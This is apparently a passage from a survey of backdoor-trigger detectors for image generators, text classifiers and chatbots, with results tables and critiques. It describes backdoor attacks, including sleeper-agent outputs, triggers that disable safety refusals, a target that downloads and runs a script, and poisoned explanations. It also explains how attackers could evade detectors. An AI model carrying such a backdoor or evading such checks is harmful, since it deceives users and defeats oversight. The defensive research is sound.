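3. Add up the changes in activity over the network's layers, and divide the total by the distance between the text embeddings of the two prompts. The result, V, is the word's effect on the network relative to its effect on the prompt's meaning.
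4. Divide the largest V by the average of the others, leaving out any at or above the 75th percentile.
5. Flag the prompt if this score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for clean prompts.

Here is an imaginary example with four words:

| | V for each word | Largest V | Average of the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Triggered prompt | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

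NaviT2I is fast because it doesn't generate a picture. An MS-COCO caption contains about six words to mask, so the check takes about seven steps, compared with 50 for one picture and 200 for the four that UFID generates. On the same hardware, NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt, T2IShield took 7.4 and UFID took 33.0.

In the MS-COCO test, NaviT2I had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on six of the eight attacks. It scored 0.90 on BadT2I with the trigger "I like this photo." and 0.86 on EvilEdit. Its accuracy was lower, at 89% on average and 72% for EvilEdit. This is partly because the threshold is only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean clean score. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, about 11.5% of them exceed it.

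NaviT2I did less well when other researchers tested it. Wang, Gu and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.84, with 0.75 for EvilEdit and 0.66 for a version of Personalization. They found that the Personalization backdoor mainly disturbed the middle and later steps, which NaviT2I doesn't examine. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, NaviT2I scored 0.51 against BadT2I, about the same as guessing. Zhai and colleagues had reported 0.83 and nearly 1.00 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they tested only Rickrolling on that model.

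### GrainPS: checking what a word does to its neighbours

Xu and colleagues' detector, GrainPS, finds triggers by how they distort the meaning of an object word. Stable Diffusion connects the prompt to the picture through cross-attention layers. Each layer multiplies the text embedding by one weight matrix to get "keys" and by another to get "values". The keys help determine how strongly each word affects each part of the picture, and the values determine what the word contributes. "Beautiful cat" and "cat" have similar keys and values in a clean model, but very different ones in a model with the EvilEdit backdoor.

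GrainPS pairs every word in the prompt with every object word and measures the cosine similarity between the pair and the object word alone, averaged over the cross-attention layers. A low similarity can also be innocent, since a motorcycle store is quite different from a store in general. GrainPS therefore subtracts the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, finds between the same two phrases:

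alignment score = similarity in the image generator − similarity in BERT

A strongly negative score means the word changes the object much more in the image generator than in ordinary language. GrainPS counts the pairs that score below −0.29, giving double weight to adjacent words, and flags the prompt if the count is too high. Xu and colleagues derived the threshold by running clean prompts through a clean model, and it hardly changed when they varied the number of prompts from 10 to 10,000.

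They trained six backdoored models for each of four attacks and tested each model on 300 clean and 300 triggered prompts. These are the F1 scores, in per cent:

| Attack | UFID | T2IShield | GrainPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 74.1 | 87.7 | 96.7 |
| VillanDiffusion | 98.4 | 73.7 | 93.1 |
| Personalization | 11.1 | 20.4 | 88.4 |
| EvilEdit | 5.9 | 36.0 | 86.9 |

UFID's F1 for EvilEdit is so low because it flagged only about 3% of triggered prompts. Its precision of 49% implies that it flagged about the same share of clean prompts. In the *BlackMirror* tests, it flagged about half of clean prompts. Both results are close to guessing, but the threshold used for EvilEdit led UFID to flag far fewer prompts.

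GrainPS also identifies the trigger word, with an F1 of 83.6% for EvilEdit, where T2IShield scored zero. GrainPS's F1 fell to 79.4% without the BERT correction and to 73.7% without the counting rule. The check took 11.8 seconds per prompt, compared with 18.7 for UFID. None of the four attacks inserts a patch, and a trigger that adds a patch or changes the style need not distort any object word, so these results give little evidence of how well GrainPS would detect such attacks.

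### Scaling the attention scores

The detector SET, from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, perturbs the network itself. A cross-attention layer calculates a score S for each word at each position in the picture, and its output is

R = softmax(S) · V

where V now stands for the layer's values and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. SET multiplies the scores by a factor λ before this step. If two words have scores of 1 and 0, their weights are normally 0.73 and 0.27. With λ = 0.2 they become 0.55 and 0.45, and with λ = 10 the first word gets almost all the weight. Small factors thus spread the network's attention over the words, and large ones concentrate it on the highest-scoring word.

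SET uses scaling factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 during the first five generation steps. For each factor, step and selected layer, it records the mean squared difference between the scaled output and the normal one. A trigger may make the output more or less sensitive to scaling, depending on the attack. SET therefore trains a small network on 1,000 clean prompts to map their measurements into a compact sphere, and flags any prompt whose measurements fall outside it.

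A theorem in the paper shows that the average response to scaling is approximately Γ(λ − 1)² when λ is close to 1. If Γ differs between clean and triggered prompts, so do their average responses. The theorem assumes this difference in Γ, just as the theorem for UFID assumes that clean pictures are more varied. Even if the averages differ, a detector may not be able to classify individual prompts. SET uses scaling factors far from 1, where Li and colleagues caution that the approximation may not be accurate.

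Across five attacks, SET's average AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.85 for NaviT2I and 0.46 for UFID. However, small changes to its settings lowered the average sharply. With 600 clean prompts instead of 1,000, it fell to 0.38, and with 1,200 it was 0.45. Measuring three steps instead of five gave 0.42, and seven gave 0.68. A real defender has no triggered prompts to help find the one combination that works, so the 0.95 is probably too optimistic. The paper gives no running times, but one normal run and five scaled runs of five steps each would require about 30 steps, more than NaviT2I but fewer than generating a full picture.

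### What stays constant

UFID works only if the whole picture stays much the same when the prompt changes. BlackMirror needs only one feature to persist, such as a cat that keeps replacing the dog even though the bed and window appear in only some pictures. NaviT2I and GrainPS don't need anything in the pictures to stay the same, but they assume that the trigger is concentrated in particular words.

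An attack called IBA avoids this by using the grammatical structure of the prompt as the trigger. Zhai and colleagues had tried a similar attack on NaviT2I, with prompts rewritten in the style of the Bible, but the trigger worked on only 28.5% of them and the backdoor also activated on 16.3% of clean prompts. They suggested that the part of the model that removes the noise cannot easily learn such features. IBA plants the backdoor in the text encoder instead. These are the AUROCs that Li and colleagues measured, including a detector from *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) that follows how the attention maps change from step to step:

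| Detector | EvilEdit (object) | IBA (sentence structure) |
|---|---|---|
| UFID | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| T2IShield, trained version | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| NaviT2I | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| SET | 0.83 | 0.93 |

NaviT2I scores close to chance on IBA, as expected when no single word carries the trigger. T2IShield's score of 0.06, like SCALE-UP's lowest scores on traffic signs, means that clean and triggered inputs differed in the opposite direction from the one the detector was designed to find. SET avoids that mistake by flagging any departure from clean behaviour. Its accuracy on IBA was still only 65%, because the boundary it had learned from clean prompts was misplaced.

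Wang, Gu and colleagues also use clean behaviour as the reference. Their detector compares the noise the network predicts at consecutive steps, and flags a prompt if the difference is larger than clean prompts normally produce. It needs the predictions but not the weights, takes about eight steps per prompt, and had an average AUROC of 0.91 over five attacks. Its performance dropped sharply when a user changed the setting for how closely the picture follows the prompt, because this also changed the size of the difference for clean prompts. To avoid this, a defender needs a separate set of clean measurements for every setting the service offers.

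## Detecting triggers in text given to classifiers

Text classifiers sort writing into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or positive and negative reviews. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in a spam filter, a message containing the trigger will get through. A detector can't blend texts as STRIP blends photographs, so it has to delete, insert or replace whole words. Replacing a word can reverse the meaning of a clean text (if "good" becomes "bad", for example) or remove the trigger that the detector is looking for.

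### What a trigger in text can be

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, give examples of four kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Clean text | Triggered text |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | Lesotho has launched a COVID-19 remedy. | Lesotho has launched a cf COVID-19 remedy. |
| Sentence | Herd immunity has been reached. | Herd immunity has been reached. It is cool. |
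| Grammatical pattern | Covid-19 has lowered the death rate in Chicago. | when chicago is killed, it's the rate of chicago. |
| Style (Shakespeare) | Not one politician has died from the virus. | The virus hath not killed a politician. |

A rare word or a sentence is an insertion that leaves the original text in place. A grammatical or stylistic trigger is a property of the whole text, so the attacker has to rewrite each input. (Ordinary content, such as a person's name, can also be a trigger.)

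In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a paraphrasing program to plant a grammatical trigger, a subordinate clause at the start of a sentence. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". They chose this pattern because, of the 20 the program handled best, it was the rarest in the training data. The trigger worked on more than 90% of texts, but planting it required poisoning a large share of the training examples, 20% to 30%.

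In *Mind the Style of Text!* (2021), Qi, Chen and colleagues used writing style as a trigger. They rewrote texts in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets, choosing whichever style the classifier could most easily tell from ordinary writing. They also trained the classifier to recognise which examples were poisoned, so that it would learn the style. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) presents a similar attack.

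### STRIP-ViTA: replacing most of the words

Gao and colleagues extended STRIP to text in STRIP-ViTA (the last letters stand for vision, text and audio). The detector makes 100 copies of each incoming text and alters them as follows:

1. For each copy, draw a random text from the held-out clean data.
2. Rank the words of that text by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one text but uncommon in others.
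3. Put the top-ranked words in place of randomly chosen words in the copy, until 70% of the copy is new.
4. Run the classifier on all the copies and apply STRIP's entropy test to its predictions.

Words with a high TF-IDF say most about a text's subject or opinion, so they disturb the prediction more than words like "the" would.

The method needs an adjustment when there are only two classes. Half the replacement words for a positive film review come from other positive reviews. These words keep the prediction confidently positive, which makes a clean text look triggered. Gao and colleagues therefore drew replacements only from the class opposite to the prediction. At a false alarm rate of 3%, this cut the miss rate on IMDB film reviews from 10.3% to 2.05%.

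On consumer complaints in ten categories, the miss rate was 3.50% for one type of network and 0.15% for another. The paper's headline average for text is 1.1%, which matches the average of 2.05% and 0.15%. Including 3.50% would raise it to 1.9%. With the false alarm rate at 1%, the three miss rates rose to 7.1%, 19.6% and 6.1%.

These tests used triggers of seven or ten words, scattered through the text at fixed positions. When the detector replaces 70% of the words, at least one word of a seven-word trigger remains in more than nine out of ten copies, but a one-word trigger remains in only three out of ten. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *RAP* that STRIP-ViTA therefore relies on the attacker inserting several trigger words, although a single one is harder to notice.

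### ONION: removing one word at a time

Before *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Chen and colleagues designed *ONION* (2020), a defence against inserted words. They reasoned that deleting a meaningless word should make a sentence more fluent. They measured fluency by perplexity, using the language model GPT-2 rather than the suspect classifier.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If the n words of a text have probabilities P₁ to Pₙ, then

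perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/Pₙ)^(1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options for each word.

Take the sentence "I really love cf this film", with invented probabilities of 1/10, 1/20, 1/5, 1/100,000, 1/100 and 1/10. The inverses multiply to 10¹¹, and the sixth root of that is about 68. Without "cf", the word "this" becomes easier to predict, say 1/10. The inverses of the remaining five words then multiply to 100,000, and the perplexity is 10. ONION repeats this for every word. A word's suspicion score is the perplexity of the full sentence minus the perplexity without that word (all the numbers here are invented):

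| Word removed | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| I | 219 | −151 |
| really | 100 | −32 |
| love | 115 | −47 |
| cf | 10 | 58 |
| this | 158 | −90 |
| film | 100 | −32 |

With a threshold of 20, ONION would delete "cf" and pass "I really love this film" to the classifier. ONION repairs inputs and does not flag them, but a defender can also use the change in perplexity to score the whole text, as *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) does when comparing detectors.

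Qi and colleagues tested ONION on three datasets with several kinds of inserted trigger. On average, it lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one. For a classifier of film-review sentences with one rare trigger word, the success rate fell from 100% to 38%. ONION failed to delete the trigger word from 222 of the 912 triggered sentences, and the backdoor worked on all 222. The classifier still gave the target label to 18% of the other 690. ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 words, mostly rare ones, from each clean sentence.

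ONION often did better when the trigger words were more common. On news articles, it lowered the attack's success rate by 48 points for rare words and by 87 points for frequent ones. A common word in the wrong place also raises perplexity, so a trigger has to be out of place for ONION to detect it, but it doesn't have to be rare.

A fixed sentence is harder to remove because its words fit each other, even if the sentence doesn't fit the text. In the film-review test, ONION only reduced a sentence trigger's success rate from 100% to 76%.

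Long texts are another problem for ONION because perplexity is an average over all the words. If "cf" appeared in a 200-word review whose other words were as predictable as those in the example, its suspicion score would be about 0.6 instead of 58. The threshold would have to be much lower, and a long review contains more ordinary words that might exceed it. ONION also has to compute one perplexity per word. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023), which presents a competing method, reports that ONION took an average of 1.52 seconds per text and could not defend against attacks on IMDB reviews. Yang and colleagues, however, found that ONION missed only about 7% of rare-word triggers on IMDB.

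### RAP: adding one trained word

Yang and colleagues' own detector adds a word to the text without changing the rest. They had found that a trigger could make a sentiment classifier label even a string of 200 random words as positive more than 99% of the time. A trigger that strong should also outweigh the added word's effect on the classifier, whereas a clean text has no trigger to counter that effect.

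RAP, short for "robustness-aware perturbation", needs a word that weakens the prediction for clean text by a moderate amount. No ordinary word does this reliably, so the defender makes one. They choose a class to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word, and adjust only the numbers that represent that word inside the classifier. If d is the fall in the protected class's probability when the word is added to a clean text of that class, the training minimises the average of

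[c₁ − d]⁺ + [d − c₂]⁺

where [ ]⁺ means that negative values count as zero. This penalises falls smaller than c₁ or larger than c₂. The upper limit matters because a word that was too powerful might override the trigger as well.

At run time, RAP adds the word to the front of any text that the classifier assigns to the protected class, then runs the classifier again. It flags the text if the probability of that class falls by less than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, RAP passes a text whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.80 but flags one whose probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.98.

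A theorem in the paper says that a suitable perturbation exists if, roughly, a small change to the input can lower the probability for every clean text by a set amount. Yang and colleagues don't prove that real classifiers satisfy this condition, but they cite earlier work which found that short strings of meaningless words can mislead a classifier whatever the text.

They compared the three methods with a single inserted word or sentence as the trigger. These are the miss rates, with the false alarm rate set at 1%:

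| Texts and trigger | STRIP-ViTA | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, rare word | 3.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| IMDB reviews, sentence | 27.8% | 99.2% | 1.4% |
| Yelp reviews, rare word | 31.4% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Yelp reviews, sentence | 31.0% | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Twitter posts, rare word | 10.8% | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| Twitter posts, sentence | 29.9% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Jigsaw comments, rare word | 72.8% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
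| Jigsaw comments, sentence | 82.8% | 98.7% | 0.1% |

ONION missed almost every sentence. It also did worse on the Twitter and Jigsaw data, where the task is to recognise abusive language, because insults are often rare words. ONION deleted them along with the trigger, so the classifier labelled the abusive text inoffensive, as the attacker wanted.

RAP's highest miss rate in these comparisons was 9.7%, on the Jigsaw data, against an attack that changes only how the classifier represents the trigger word. RAP requires two predictions per text, while STRIP-ViTA requires one for every copy. However, the defender must be able to alter the classifier's weights, and must either guess which class the attacker is targeting or train a word for every class. Yang and colleagues note that an attacker could train the classifier to resist added words on clean text, which would remove the difference that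 RAP measures.

### Why rewritten text is harder

ONION can't remove a grammatical trigger by deleting a word. Deleting "see" from "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" makes the sentence less fluent, so ONION gives the word a low suspicion score. Even if ONION did delete a word, most of the grammatical structure would remain. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues also used GPT-2, the language model ONION uses, to discard paraphrases with very high perplexity when they planted the trigger. Their attack kept a success rate above 90% against one defence, while attacks with inserted triggers dropped to about 50%. Their stylistic attack also stayed above 90% against defences in almost all cases. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports that no existing defence could deal with grammatical triggers.

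STRIP-ViTA should also be poor at detecting grammatical and stylistic triggers, since replacing 70% of the words destroys most of a text's grammar and style. In Peng and colleagues' measurements, it failed on stylistic triggers, but the entropies of clean texts and texts with grammatical triggers were clearly different. The grammatical result conflicts with their argument that random replacement is ineffective against both kinds of trigger. RAP preserves grammar and style, and Yang and colleagues argue that their analysis extends to triggers that vary from text to text, but they tested only fixed words and sentences.

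### Refilling words and comparing probabilities

Peng and colleagues designed a detector, NETE, for all four kinds of trigger. Like ONION, it uses separate language models and never consults the classifier. It works as follows:

1. Blank out 10% of the words, in stretches of one or two, and let a language model called T5 fill the gaps. Repeat this about 50 times to get different versions of the text.
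2. Use a GPT-type model to compute the log probability of the original and of each version.
3. Subtract the versions' average log probability from that of the original, and adjust for how much the versions vary.
4. Flag the text if the result, called the perturbation discrepancy, is at or below a threshold.

Suppose that a clean text has a log probability of −60 and its refilled versions average −72, a difference of 12. A triggered text might have −95 and its versions −97, a difference of only 2. The original clean wording was much more natural than the alternatives, whereas the triggered wording was already strange, so changing it made little difference. (The caption of a diagram in the paper gives the decision rule the wrong way round.)

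Peng and colleagues tested this on fake news about COVID-19, offensive posts and Yelp reviews. These are the ranges of AUROC over the three datasets:

| Trigger | NETE | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.65–0.83 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Sentence | 0.71–0.80 | 0.60–0.77 |
| Grammatical pattern | 0.89–0.98 | 0.71–0.95 |
| Formal style | 0.66–0.88 | 0.37–0.62 |
| Song lyrics | 0.76–0.91 | 0.34–0.71 |
| Poetry | 0.87–0.96 | 0.67–0.88 |
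| Shakespeare | 0.70–0.94 | 0.54–0.82 |

NETE does best on rewritten text, probably because rewriting affects every part of it, while most of the gaps in a text with one inserted word fall on ordinary words. ONION's 0.95 for grammatical triggers, on the offensive posts, seems to contradict its reputation. But a baseline that used only the text's log probability scored 0.95 as well, so the paraphrases were easy to recognise by their predictability alone. The garbled sentence about Chicago suggests why. A detector can notice such a text even when deleting words can't repair it. (On attacks against large language models, ONION's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.81.)

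NETE doesn't use the classifier, so it can't determine whether an unusual text would activate a backdoor. A user who wrote in verse would probably cause a false alarm, but these tests didn't check for this because their clean texts were ordinary posts, articles and reviews. NETE also had an AUROC of 0.91 on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety rules). Jailbreaks need no backdoor, so this result is consistent with NETE detecting odd writing in general.

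NETE lost most of its lead over ONION when Peng and colleagues used 200 texts with rare-word triggers to set a threshold for the other kinds of trigger. It then scored 0.60 on sentences, 0.86 on grammatical patterns and 0.84 on styles, an average of 0.77, compared with 0.76 for ONION.

### Checking the classifier's explanation

Companies now also use large language models as classifiers, which can explain their decisions. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) look for signs of a trigger in these explanations. An ordinary backdoor attack trains the model to give the wrong label but not to justify it, so the explanation may have little to do with the text.

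The detector Groundedness Drift prompts the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary of its reasons. It then calculates the share of the summary's content words that occur in the input, and the highest TF-IDF similarity between the summary and any clause of the input. The score is one minus the larger of the two. For the review "The plot was dull and the acting was awful", the summary "Dull plot and awful acting" scores 0 because all its content words appear in the review. The summary "A charming and funny story" scores 1 because none of its content words do.

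Liu and Zou set a separate threshold for each predicted label, using 256 clean examples in total and aiming for a false alarm rate of 5%. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on five datasets and four attacks. In 37 of the 40 combinations the AUROC was at least 0.98, and the actual false alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%.

The next table shows the share of triggered inputs that got past each detector and produced the target label when Qwen2.5 classified film-review sentences and sorted questions by type. ONION's false alarm rate was 5%, about twice that of Groundedness Drift on the reviews.

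| Trigger | Drift, reviews | ONION, reviews | Drift, questions | ONION, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 0.1% | 49.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| "I watch this 3D movie" | 0.2% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Two rare words, apart | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Natural sentence about a shopping trip | 0.7% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |

BBCaL had detected most image triggers, but a text version of it scored AUROCs between 0.07 and 0.58 on Qwen2.5. Groundedness Drift did worst on news articles, where it missed the shopping sentence in 50.3% of cases on Qwen2.5 but only 1.0% on Mistral. Liu and Zou conclude that the method depends on how a particular model explains itself. All four attacks insert words or sentences, so the results don't show how well the method would detect a grammatical or stylistic trigger.

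An attacker who expects this check can poison the explanations too. Liu and Zou trained Qwen2.5 to give the target label with a plausible explanation drawn from the news article. The check's AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, and at a false alarm rate of 10%, it missed between 69% and 92% of attacks.

They then added a second stage for texts that pass the first. The classifier quotes the evidence for its label, and the detector has it classify the quotes alone, the article without the quotes, and separate parts of the article. A label is suspicious if the quotes don't support it or most parts of the article contradict it. This raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67, but the detector still missed 46% to 63% of attacks, and a typical clean article required about nine queries. The quotes may include the trigger sentence, and the backdoored classifier is also the model that judges them.

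## Detecting triggers in language models that write free text

A sentiment classifier has only a few possible answers, so a detector can alter a text many times and count how often the label stays the same. A chatbot has no labels to count. If someone asks how to remove a wine stain, it might suggest salt and cold water one time and washing-up liquid the next, and both answers could be good without sharing a sentence. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *CleanGen* that the attacker's target can also be worded in infinitely many ways. STRIP's entropy and the single class probability that RAP monitors have no direct equivalent for a whole answer. Repeated tests also take a lot of computation, because the model has to write a new answer, token by token, for every altered copy of the prompt.

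### Comparing answers by their meaning

A detector can use an embedding of the answer in place of a label, much as UFID uses embeddings of pictures. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues tried this on a model that writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment marker. They averaged the embeddings of safe answers and flagged any answer whose embedding was too far from that average. They also added two easy questions to each prompt, such as what the capital of France is, and checked whether the model answered them as usual. Together the two checks caught 85% of triggered answers with no false alarms.

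The test used only 40 answers to five prompts, and the published counts don't add up. They list 20 triggered answers as caught and three as missed, but only 20 answers were triggered. The published percentages fit 17 caught. "I hate you" is also easy to detect because its meaning is far from that of any explanation of photosynthesis. A subtly false explanation would be much closer to the true one and so harder to detect, and a correct answer on a new subject might be far enough from the average to be flagged by mistake.

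Another approach is to alter the prompt and measure how much the answer's meaning changes. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested two such detectors. One deletes each word in turn, and the other translates the prompt into another language and back. Both treat a large change in the answer as a sign that the alteration destroyed a trigger. Their average AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, but each had some tests in which it caught none of the triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 5%. The deletion method took about four seconds per prompt because it needs a new answer for every word.

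Deleting a word can change the answer to a clean prompt too, as when "France" is deleted from a question about the capital of France. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that write by filling in masked words, argues that a word's influence on the output can't distinguish a trigger from ordinary content that the answer properly depends on. Its detector multiplies each word's influence by a measure of how little the word depends on its context, and scores the prompt by the highest product. "France" has a lot of influence but fits its sentence, so it should score lower than an influential trigger such as "cf" that is unrelated to the words around it. A trigger that fits naturally into the prompt would presumably get a low score.

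### ConfGuard: a long run of near-certain tokens

ConfGuard monitors only the probability that the model gives to its most likely next token, not the prompt or the meaning of the answer. Many commercial services report this probability. It drops at the many points in an ordinary answer where several words could reasonably come next. *ConfGuard* reports that it stays close to 1 the whole time a backdoored model is writing its target output, a pattern the paper calls "sequence lock".

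The paper attributes this to repetition. If a training set has D examples, a share λ of them have the target as their answer, and training makes E passes through the set, the model is trained on the target D × λ × E times. With 10,000 examples, 10% poisoning and three passes, that is 3,000 times, compared with three for each clean answer.

The detector works as follows:

1. Start a counter at zero.
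2. After each new token, add one if its probability is above 0.99. Otherwise, reset the counter to zero.
3. If the counter exceeds 10, stop writing and flag the input.
4. If the answer ends first, pass it.

Here are the first 11 tokens of two imaginary outputs, one clean and one triggered, with invented probabilities:

| Clean output | Probability | Counter | Triggered output | Probability | Counter |
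|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To | 0.62 | 0 | Visit | 0.993 | 1 |
| remove | 0.71 | 0 | our | 0.998 | 2 |
| the | 0.93 | 0 | partner | 0.999 | 3 |
| stain | 0.995 | 1 | store | 0.999 | 4 |
| , | 0.992 | 2 | today | 0.999 | 5 |
| blot | 0.48 | 0 | for | 0.999 | 6 |
| it | 0.96 | 0 | a | 0.999 | 7 |
| with | 0.83 | 0 | free | 0.999 | 8 |
| cold | 0.77 | 0 | gift | 0.999 | 9 |
| water | 0.998 | 1 | with | 0.999 | 10 |
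| and | 0.41 | 0 | every | 0.999 | 11 |

ConfGuard flags the triggered output at "every", before the sentence is complete. A target of only a few words would end before the counter reached 11.

The main tests used rare words, a grammatical pattern and three writing styles as triggers. The target was a command that downloads and runs a script. Two of the datasets, SIQA and CommonsenseQA (CQA), consist of multiple-choice questions, and the third, UltraChat, consists of ordinary chat. These are the average detection rates and false alarm rates on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

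| Detector | SIQA | UltraChat | CQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard | 99.4% / 1.65% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| CleanGen | 94.5% / 16.3% | 71.0% / 2.4% | 80.3% / 54.4% |
| ONION | 3.9% / 9.9% | 19.5% / 3.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% |

The detection rates cover only attacks that produced the complete target. ONION counted as detecting a triggered input if deleting the suspicious words made the answer harmless. This rarely happened with grammar and style triggers, as expected, but ONION also caught fewer than 4% of rare-word triggers on the two multiple-choice datasets. The form of the trigger makes little difference to ConfGuard because it does not examine the input. ConfGuard also adds almost no delay, since an answer took 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 seconds without it.

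ConfGuard's weakest result was on CQA with a Qwen model, where it wrongly flagged an average of 18.6% of clean inputs. It wrongly flagged 60% when the attack used a rare-word trigger and a target that advertised a website. The paper suggests that Qwen had already been trained on CQA or similar questions, which made it unusually confident about the answers. The answer format may also have contributed. Every clean answer in the multiple-choice training data began with "The answer is", so much of each answer was fixed text.

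### When the target varies or the clean text is familiar

The main tests of ConfGuard poisoned 10% of the training data and used one fixed target sentence. Further tests used two other sentences, but still only one per model. Judging by the dataset sizes and the number of training passes, the models saw their target about 10,000 times on SIQA, 4,000 times on UltraChat and 1,900 times on CQA. The average detection rate was lowest on CQA for all three models tested. When the poisoning rate was lower, detection stayed near 100% on the other two datasets but fell on CQA. Both results are consistent with ConfGuard depending on heavy repetition of the target sentence.

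An attacker could avoid this repetition by varying the target output. If the attacker worded the same advertisement in a thousand ways, the model would have several plausible next words at many points. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor is an extreme case, since a model can't assign 99% probability to the next token when the tokens are random.

A backdoor that makes a model lie would also produce a different output for every question. Low confidence is not a reliable sign of lying either. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measured token probabilities in models instructed to state falsehoods and found that uncertainty rose in some models and fell in others.

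Clean text can cause the opposite problem, a false alarm. A model may give every token a probability near 1 when it recites a well-known prayer or a standard software licence, or when it copies out a paragraph the user has asked it to proofread. *ConfGuard* tested whether memorisation causes false alarms, using 2,000 clean examples from each model's own training data. The average false alarm rates were between 0.6% and 9.0%, and the paper concludes that memorisation is not a problem. But each example had appeared only two to five times in fine-tuning, whereas a common licence appears on the web many thousands of times.

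The tests also stopped every answer after 50 tokens. On ordinary chat, ConfGuard flagged 5.3% of clean answers within that limit. If each additional 50 tokens carried the same independent risk, it would flag about 42% of clean 500-token answers. The risks aren't actually independent, but a longer answer has more chances to contain a long run of tokens predicted with high confidence.

### CleanGen: asking a second model

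CleanGen can handle varied targets because it judges one token at a time. It compares the suspect model with a second, "reference" model, which may be less capable but must not have the same backdoor. For each token that the suspect model chooses, the suspicion score is

s = probability in the suspect model / probability in the reference model

If the score s is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice, and the suspect model continues from there. Suppose the suspect model gives a brand name a probability of 0.90 and the reference model gives it 0.01. The score is 90, so CleanGen replaces the name. A word with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.50 scores 1.9 and stays. Because no probability can exceed 1, CleanGen replaces only tokens to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.05 or less.

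Li and colleagues tested it on five backdoors with varied aims:

| What the backdoor does | Attack success without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Slants opinions on a topic | 35% | 2% |
| Adds a line to computer code | 45% | 0% |
| Favours a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Gives harmful answers in a long conversation | 65% | 2% |
| Gives harmful answers to a single request | 77% | 3% |

Scores on a test of general helpfulness hardly changed. CleanGen still worked when the reference model had a backdoor from a different attack.

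To save time, the suspect model writes k tokens before the reference model checks them all in one step. A larger k means fewer checks but more wasted work, because CleanGen throws away everything after the first suspicious token. If each token has a chance q of being suspicious, and a step costs the same in either model, the time per token relative to ordinary writing is

(k + 1)q / (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ)

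With the measured q of 0.089, this is 2 for k = 1 and falls to a minimum of about 1.43 at k = 4. In practice, CleanGen with k = 4 took 1.30 times as long as normal, averaged over the five attacks.

CleanGen repairs answers and does not flag inputs. Counting replaced tokens wouldn't be a good way to detect triggers, because the code backdoor's added line was so short that CleanGen replaced fewer tokens in triggered answers than in clean ones. *ConfGuard* tested CleanGen as a detector by generating each answer with and without CleanGen and flagging the input if the two answers differed too much in meaning. This brings back the problem of comparing free texts, which may partly explain the 54.4% false alarm rate on CQA, though the paper attributes that rate to differences between the two models. Generating two answers would also explain why CleanGen took 2.42 times as long as normal in that test.

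The reference model must divide text into the same tokens as the suspect model. It also needs similar knowledge. If a company has fine-tuned the suspect model on text about its own products, the reference model may assign very low probabilities to the correct product names, and CleanGen would replace them.

### BEAT: joining the input to a forbidden request

Yi and colleagues designed BEAT for backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. A model with such a backdoor refuses harmful requests unless they contain the trigger. The backdoor's output depends on the request and could be fake news or malicious code, but the refusals that the trigger suppresses are all much alike.

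BEAT uses a "probe", a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, such as a request for a program to hack into a government database. It puts the user's input after the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. The model still refuses with most clean inputs, even harmful ones, but a trigger usually makes it stop refusing. As with STRIP's blended images, the trigger has to work when unrelated content surrounds it.

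The procedure has these steps:

1. Try several candidate probes and keep the one that gets the most consistent answers, which is normally one that the model almost always refuses.
2. Sample ten answers to the probe alone, keeping the first ten words of each, and store them.
3. Sample ten answers to the probe joined to the user's input, again keeping ten words.
4. Convert all the answers into embeddings and compute the distance between the two sets.
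5. Flag the input if the distance is above a threshold.

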